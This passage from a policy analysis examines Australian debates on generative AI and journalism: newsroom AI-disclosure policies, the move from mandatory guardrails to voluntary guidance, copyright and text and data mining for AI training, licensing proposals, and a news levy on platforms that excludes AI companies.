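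ACMA acknowledged that many online news services fall outside those rules. Its preferred option would have done little to change that, because a framework law could cover only what was covered by the laws that referred to it. ACMA also expected the guardrails to overlap with the powers it would have gained under the misinformation bill, for example on risk assessments and complaints.

In its submission to the department, ACMA cited the centre's 2023 report on generative AI and journalism as evidence that Australian newsrooms were cautious about the technology and that many had policies on it or were writing them.

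The journalists' union, the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), wanted the opposite legal structure. MEAA's *Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) called for an economy-wide AI Act and a well-funded independent regulator. The union was worried about job losses and worsening conditions, and argued that the public must be able to trust that AI has not compromised the work of journalists and artists. Labelling would address only part of this concern, because readers could learn from a label that AI wrote a story, but reporters could still lose their jobs to AI.

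### What newsrooms disclose

The centre bases its case for disclosure on audience trust, though it accepted in 2023 that nobody could identify every use of AI. In practice, publishers have to decide which uses their audiences need to know about, and the centre's 2025 newsroom study shows that they differ on this.

Attard and colleagues interviewed 19 editors and product leads from 14 media organisations between August and November 2024, so the fieldwork overlapped with the guardrails consultation. The workshop that November had 16 participants, including representatives of technology companies, and took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear without identifying the speaker. The study is good evidence of how editors were thinking and what their policies required, but it did not test how often newsrooms followed those policies.

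The ABC's guidance separates "significant" from "incidental" use. Staff must disclose significant uses, which are those relevant or essential to the audience's understanding of the content. Incidental uses, such as production tools that barely affect that understanding, do not always need disclosure. When in doubt, staff should treat a use as significant. If a notice within the programme is impractical, they can put it in the end credits or on a web page.

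Nine's newspapers promise to label the "rare cases" in which they publish AI-generated text or images, but they do not disclose when AI helps with research, ideas or headlines. SBS makes a general commitment to transparency, especially for news and factual content. News Corp Australia's editorial code requires an editor or authorised manager to approve AI content before publication but does not mention transparency, a notable omission given the scale of the company's automated reporting in 2023.

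These differences could leave readers unsure who or what produced an unlabelled story. It might have come from a reporter, a reporter with an AI assistant, or a machine at a publisher with no disclosure rule. Readers who become used to labels may assume that anything unlabelled is human work. A shared rule would reduce that confusion, and the ABC's approach seems the best model for one. Its test is whether AI affected what the audience would understand, so it could cover a misleading image without requiring a notice for every corrected spelling.

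The editors generally favoured openness, though they could see practical problems. One newspaper participant said the industry should not be "slipping it in under the radar". Matt Brown, the ABC's news standards editor, said he could not explain how the tools worked, which made it difficult to be open with audiences about them. He also described a test in which the ABC used AI to extend the edges of a photograph of a racing car, and the software generated distorted advertising around the track. The change had nothing to do with the race, but Brown thought it made the image untrustworthy. A label would have disclosed the problem without fixing it, and the better editorial decision was to leave the photograph unaltered.

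Disclosure can also reduce the trust it is meant to protect. Attard and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Toff and Simon, which found that audiences tend to trust news less when it carries an AI label, although listing the story's sources reduced the effect. This complicates the centre's argument but does not defeat it. Readers may react even more strongly if they learn later that a publisher concealed its use of AI, and they have an interest in knowing even if the knowledge makes them more sceptical. The finding weakens the case for leaving disclosure to each publisher, because an outlet that labels its work may lose readers' trust to a competitor that does not. A common duty to disclose would remove that advantage. The finding also suggests that a useful notice should explain what the AI did and where the facts came from.

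A journalism code would do nothing about anonymous deepfakes, but it is a better place for such a rule than guardrail 6 would have been. Editors and complaints bodies already decide whether an omission misleads an audience, and they could apply the same judgement to AI without first working out whether a petrol-price tool is high-risk.

### From mandatory guardrails to voluntary guidance

The government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the 2024 proposal so that businesses could begin adopting similar practices before any law took effect. By mid-2025 it was consulting on an expanded version, while the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, was reviewing whether existing regulation dealt adequately with AI. In its interim report that August, the commission recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished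 looking for gaps in current law.

The government's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, set aside the mandatory guardrails. The government chose instead to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, and to set up an AI Safety Institute to assess risks and advise regulators. Much of the content duty in guardrail 6 is voluntary under federal guidance from the same period, which encourages businesses to label AI-generated content, watermark it or record its origin in the file's data.

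For news, the firmer rule is the one in commercial radio's 2026 code, which ACMA can enforce.

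## Copyright, AI training and payment for news

The 2024 guardrails would have made AI developers share information about their training data, but not pay for it.

The centre had already raised the issue of payment in its 2023 submission. The submission cited an international newsroom survey in which 67% of respondents were worried about copyright. The Associated Press had just agreed to license part of its text archive to OpenAI. Davis and colleagues partly welcomed such agreements, because developers get reliable training material and publishers get paid. They also advised some scepticism, because an AI company might sign a few deals partly to forestall copyright reform or a bargaining code, or might want exclusive use of public-interest reporting.

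Davis and colleagues were more worried about deals with small newsrooms. OpenAI was giving software credits to the American Journalism Project, which supports small newsrooms in the United States. A newsroom that organises its work around a donated tool may struggle to stop using it when the terms change. They had no evidence of similar offers in Australia but assumed they would come.

Australia already had a law for a similar problem, the News Media Bargaining Code. According to the Centre for Media Transition (2026), the code put an estimated A$200–250 million a year into newsrooms for three years, until Meta announced that it would stop making deals. In August 2023 Wilding wrote that the centre had been considering the case for extending the code to generative AI. He wanted a justification that went beyond the obvious interest of leading publishers, and thought its foundation was a case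 for compensation that the researchers Evana Wright and David Lindsay had begun to sketch. The centre's submission three days earlier had mentioned a bargaining code only as something AI companies might hope to avoid, and had not recommended an extension.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

A publisher without a deal can at least use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to copy its website. The file lists the parts of the site that crawlers (programs that automatically download web pages) should not visit. The convention dates from 1994, and crawlers can ignore the request.

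In the centre's October 2024 newsletter, Miguel D'Souza reported on a check of these files at 34 major Australian publishers. The number of bots blocked ranged from none to 19, which shows that the publishers had no common approach. D'Souza gave only the range, and the number of blocked bots is a rough measure of protection, because a single crawler missing from the list can copy the whole site.

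D'Souza also described how Perplexity, an AI search company, was caught ignoring the files and then offered publishers a share of revenue when its answers featured their articles. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, had released tools for monitoring and blocking bots and planned a marketplace where sites could charge for crawling. That could give publishers some bargaining power over future copying, but it wouldn't affect copies that AI companies already had.

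### The case for an exception

In August 2025 attention shifted from individual deals to the law. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), then an interim report, was open for comment until 15 September. According to the Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*, the commission made no recommendation on copyright but asked whether Australia should introduce a text and data mining exception, and on what conditions. The exception would let developers copy protected works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Under existing Australian law they need a licence, because training a model involves copying the material at least temporarily.

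The economic case starts with the cost of getting permission. A developer can negotiate with a large publisher, but it can't feasibly do so with the owners of hundreds of millions of active websites, which supply most of the training material for large language models. In its final report that December, the Productivity Commission estimated that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, with considerable uncertainty. It also thought training models in Australia could attract data centre investment and might produce models that better reflected Australian experience.

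Foreign precedents included fair use in the United States, a general defence that courts apply case by case, and the European Union's two text and data mining exceptions, one for scientific research and one for general use. In its interim report, the commission cited a German case, *Kneschke v. LAION*, to support the view that AI training falls within a European exception. Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia, called Australia "an outlier" on copyright and said its law discouraged even Australian-born companies from training models at home.

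The legal argument is that copyright protects the way someone expresses information but not the information itself. If a local newspaper reports that the council has voted to close a swimming pool, anyone may repeat the news, but copying the article requires permission. On this view, a model that analyses a million articles for patterns uses the information in them, and the copying is only a technical step.

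### Davis's reply

Davis answered these arguments on 11 September 2025 in an article for UTS (2025). He expected generative AI to bring incremental gains at most, and quoted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the field's long record of "overoptimism". This is his weakest reply, because AI has become far more capable since he wrote and the case against an exception should not depend on AI bringing only small gains. A better argument starts from the commission's own statement that most of AI's economic benefit to Australia would come from using models rather than training them. An Australian business can use a model trained in the United States, so even very large gains from AI would not show that Australia needed the exception.

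Davis was more persuasive on the European precedents. He pointed out that many countries' exceptions rule out commercial use, and that a report for the European Parliament argued that applying the European ones to generative AI stretched the purpose of the directive that created them. The timing supports him, because the directive dates from 2019 and its consequences changed greatly with the generative AI boom a few years later, as Rita Matulionyte, a law academic at Macquarie University, says in *Do it once, do it right* (2026), published by the Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI), an Australian advocacy and research body. But the EU's general-use exception lets people mine works they have lawfully accessed, and not only for research, unless the owner has expressly reserved the rights. The commission could also point to a court decision, whereas Davis relied on criticism of that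 decision.

Davis gave some weight to the condition of lawful access. Following the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati, he argued that a work is not lawfully accessible just because it is publicly accessible. This is convincing for a pirated copy of a subscriber-only article posted on a public site. It is more contestable for an article the newspaper itself offers free, because a reader may lawfully open the page and a developer will argue that its crawler may do the same. Either way, his argument mainly concerns how to draft an exception and does not rule one out.

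His answer on expression is stronger. Generative AI finds patterns in its training material, but it also produces new text that can compete with that material. Davis cited a draft report by the US Copyright Office, which found that such output was likely to exceed fair use to the extent that it competed in the same market as the training works. AI search summaries, which the centre had listed as a risk to publishers in 2023, are an obvious example. However, courts overseas had not settled the question. A chatbot that reports the closure of the swimming pool in its own words also copies nothing that copyright protects, even though the newspaper may lose a reader.

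Davis also argued that unrestricted copying could damage AI itself. Models need reliable material, and publishers may produce less of it if they earn less from journalism. This argument is hard for supporters of an exception to dismiss because they want AI to be more useful. It is plausible but unproven. In its final report, the commission listed the size of the effect on Australian content as one of three uncertainties.

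Davis conceded that having to pay for training material could make generative AI commercially unviable. He cited a class action over pirated books that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had just settled, in which he said damages could have exceeded US$900 billion. He still argued that creators should not have to work for free so that AI companies could profit. That principle is reasonable, but if AI companies could not afford to pay, publishers would earn nothing from licensing even if the law required it. Damages for piracy are a poor guide to the price of a licence, though, and the deals AI companies have signed since suggest that they can afford at least some payment.

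The centre made its formal submission to the commission four days after the article. It says in a short summary that it drew on the 2025 newsroom study to address how to enable AI's productivity potential. The summary gives no recommendations, so this account of the centre's case against an exception relies on Davis's article, which is one researcher's argument and may differ from the submission on some points.

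### Who gets a licensing deal

Davis drew on the newsroom study when he warned that AI companies would probably set the terms of their deals with news businesses. UTS (2025) reported in August that the sector generally felt "the horse had bolted", even though many publishers had blocked AI crawlers. The Productivity Commission's interest in a copyright exception had added to the pessimism. News Corp had begun building its own system, NewsGPT, and the ABC had begun building an internal search tool. These projects might encourage AI companies to negotiate sooner.

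Large publishers have since done better than expected. PIJI reported that by September 2026 the *Guardian* and News Corp had deals that let OpenAI use their content in search results. Nine Entertainment had signed a deal with Microsoft in July. It reportedly lets Microsoft's Copilot assistant show headlines, snippets and summaries from Nine's publications, but requires it to direct users to the original sites for full articles.

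These deals cover the use of news in answers, not in training. A publisher can keep earning from answers as long as people ask about current events, but a developer that has already trained on an archive has less reason to pay for it again. Few smaller publishers have a deal of either kind. In 2023 the centre feared that small newsrooms would become dependent on AI companies, but so far the more common problem seems to be that they get no offers. Collective bargaining might help. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US body representing more than 2,000 organisations, announced a deal with the AI start-up Bria.

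### From a ruled-out exception to an opt-out

The government rejected the exception in October 2025. In a statement published by the Attorney-General's Department, it said the exception would have let AI developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". It asked its Copyright and AI Reference Group to consider a paid collective licensing system instead. The Attorney-General's Department also asked the group about the copyright status of AI-generated material and about cheaper ways to enforce copyright, possibly through a small claims forum.

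A consultation paper followed with three options for licensing, which AIIA (2025), a technology industry association, listed in its response. A small regional newspaper would fare differently under each:

- Voluntary licensing, the existing system, would leave the newspaper to negotiate for itself, and an AI company might never approach it.
- A compulsory statutory licence would pay the newspaper a share of the fees but would not let it refuse.
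- Extended collective licensing would let a collecting society negotiate on the newspaper's behalf even if it was not a member, and the newspaper could opt out.

In its final report, dated 10 December 2025, the Productivity Commission called changes to copyright law premature and proposed three years of monitoring. The government would track whether a licensing market developed for the open web, how AI affected creators' royalties and where overseas courts set the limits of fair use. If the problems remained, an independent review could then consider changing the law. The commission neither endorsed Davis's position nor recommended the exception.

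It also explained that ruling out an exception gives publishers only limited protection, because most AI training takes place overseas, where Australian copyright law does not apply. An Australian newspaper whose articles end up in an American training dataset has to sue in the United States under American law.

In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian work, including news, "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Two months later an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled confidential government consultation documents that seemed to contradict Albanese's statement. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two proposals. Under one, an AI company that had made financial deals with enough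 rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. Under the other, an AI company would sign deals with rights organisations and collecting societies, and those deals would also cover creators who were not members.

Both proposals would require creators to "digitally protect" work they wanted to keep out of training. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She had a point about the default, since creators who did nothing would be treated as consenting, but AI companies would still have to pay someone, which they would not under a plain exception. The centre's robots.txt check suggests that an opt-out would protect publishers with technical staff better than those without, if publishers' precautions are still as uneven as they were in 2024.

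Opposition grew over the following weeks. In October, foreign media groups supported Australian creators, according to News/Media Alliance's *Dozens of International Media Organizations Back Australian Creatives* (2026). In November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industries including news, told Albanese that the proposals would pay creators a tiny fraction of their work's value and end the market for voluntary licences.

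Rod Sims, the former competition regulator who led work on the bargaining code, also objected to the government's options. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026), these were by then a central fund that AI companies would pay into and a requirement that companies reach a minimum number of agreements before using unprotected material. Sims wanted AI companies to negotiate commercially or face the courts. He rejected the argument that there were too many rights holders to deal with, saying supermarkets regularly dealt with far more suppliers. The comparison works for publishers and record labels, but not for the hundreds of millions of websites that concerned the commission.

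A parliamentary committee on AI reported in late November. It backed finding a new way to compensate artists, while the music industry remained opposed to any change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music licensing body APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Bansal's *AI is learning from creators' work* (2026) reports that a large plaintiff law firm was exploring a class action by early December. The government plans to introduce copyright legislation in early 2027, a timetable that Matulionyte considers unrealistically fast.

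### A levy that leaves out AI

While the copyright debate continued, the government replaced its approach to payment for news on search and social media. Under the News Bargaining Incentive, a large platform pays a charge unless it makes enough commercial deals with Australian publishers. The centre included a review of local and international ways of funding news with its December 2025 submission on the scheme.

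In May 2026 the Centre for Media Transition told Treasury that it would prefer a simpler scheme that repealed the bargaining code, dropped the commercial deals and kept only a mandatory levy. An independent body would distribute the money to eligible publishers. The Centre was concerned that platforms would meet their obligations through a few deals with the largest companies, which would worsen media concentration. Because it expected the government to keep the deals, it also suggested a minimum number of deals for each platform, possibly rising with the size of the charge.

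A second submission that month, by Eisenberg, Attard and colleagues, covered how to distribute the levy. The centre wanted to remove the revenue threshold for small publishers and stop large ones from collecting both commercial payments and levy money. It also asked for a stronger test of professional standards and for rules on how publishers spend the money.

The government announced the final design in August, and PIJI's *Final News Bargaining Incentive draft leaves room for improvement* (2026) sets out the main terms. The charge is 2.5% of a platform's Australian digital advertising revenue. Each dollar a platform pays to a small publisher takes two dollars off the charge. To avoid the charge, a platform needs deals with six publishers, up from four in the earlier version. Publishers earning less than A$150,000 a year still cannot receive payments from the charge but can apply for separate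 grants.

That gives the centre part of what it asked for, but six deals will reach few of the industry's hundreds of small publishers. The government's rough estimates also support the centre's preference for a plain levy. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, expected publishers to gain A$200–250 million if platforms made deals and A$350–400 million a year if they paid the charge. A plain levy at the same rate would raise more than the deals, provided that platforms did not reduce the revenue they declared.

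Parliament passed the scheme in August 2026. It applies to companies such as Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn as search and social media businesses, and does not require AI companies to pay for using news. Mulino said the government had "consciously separated" AI from the scheme because it was dealing with AI through copyright. Researchers at the University of Canberra and RMIT University had asked the government to include generative AI in the scheme. In 2023 the Centre for Media Transition had been interested in extending the bargaining code to AI, but its published summary of its levy submissions mentions "future proofing" and not AI.

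Nearly one in ten Australians used tools such as ChatGPT to get news in 2026, according to University of Canberra research cited by PIJI. Until the copyright bill passes, a publisher whose reporting those tools use depends on a private deal or a lawsuit. If the training took place overseas, the publisher would have to sue in a foreign court.
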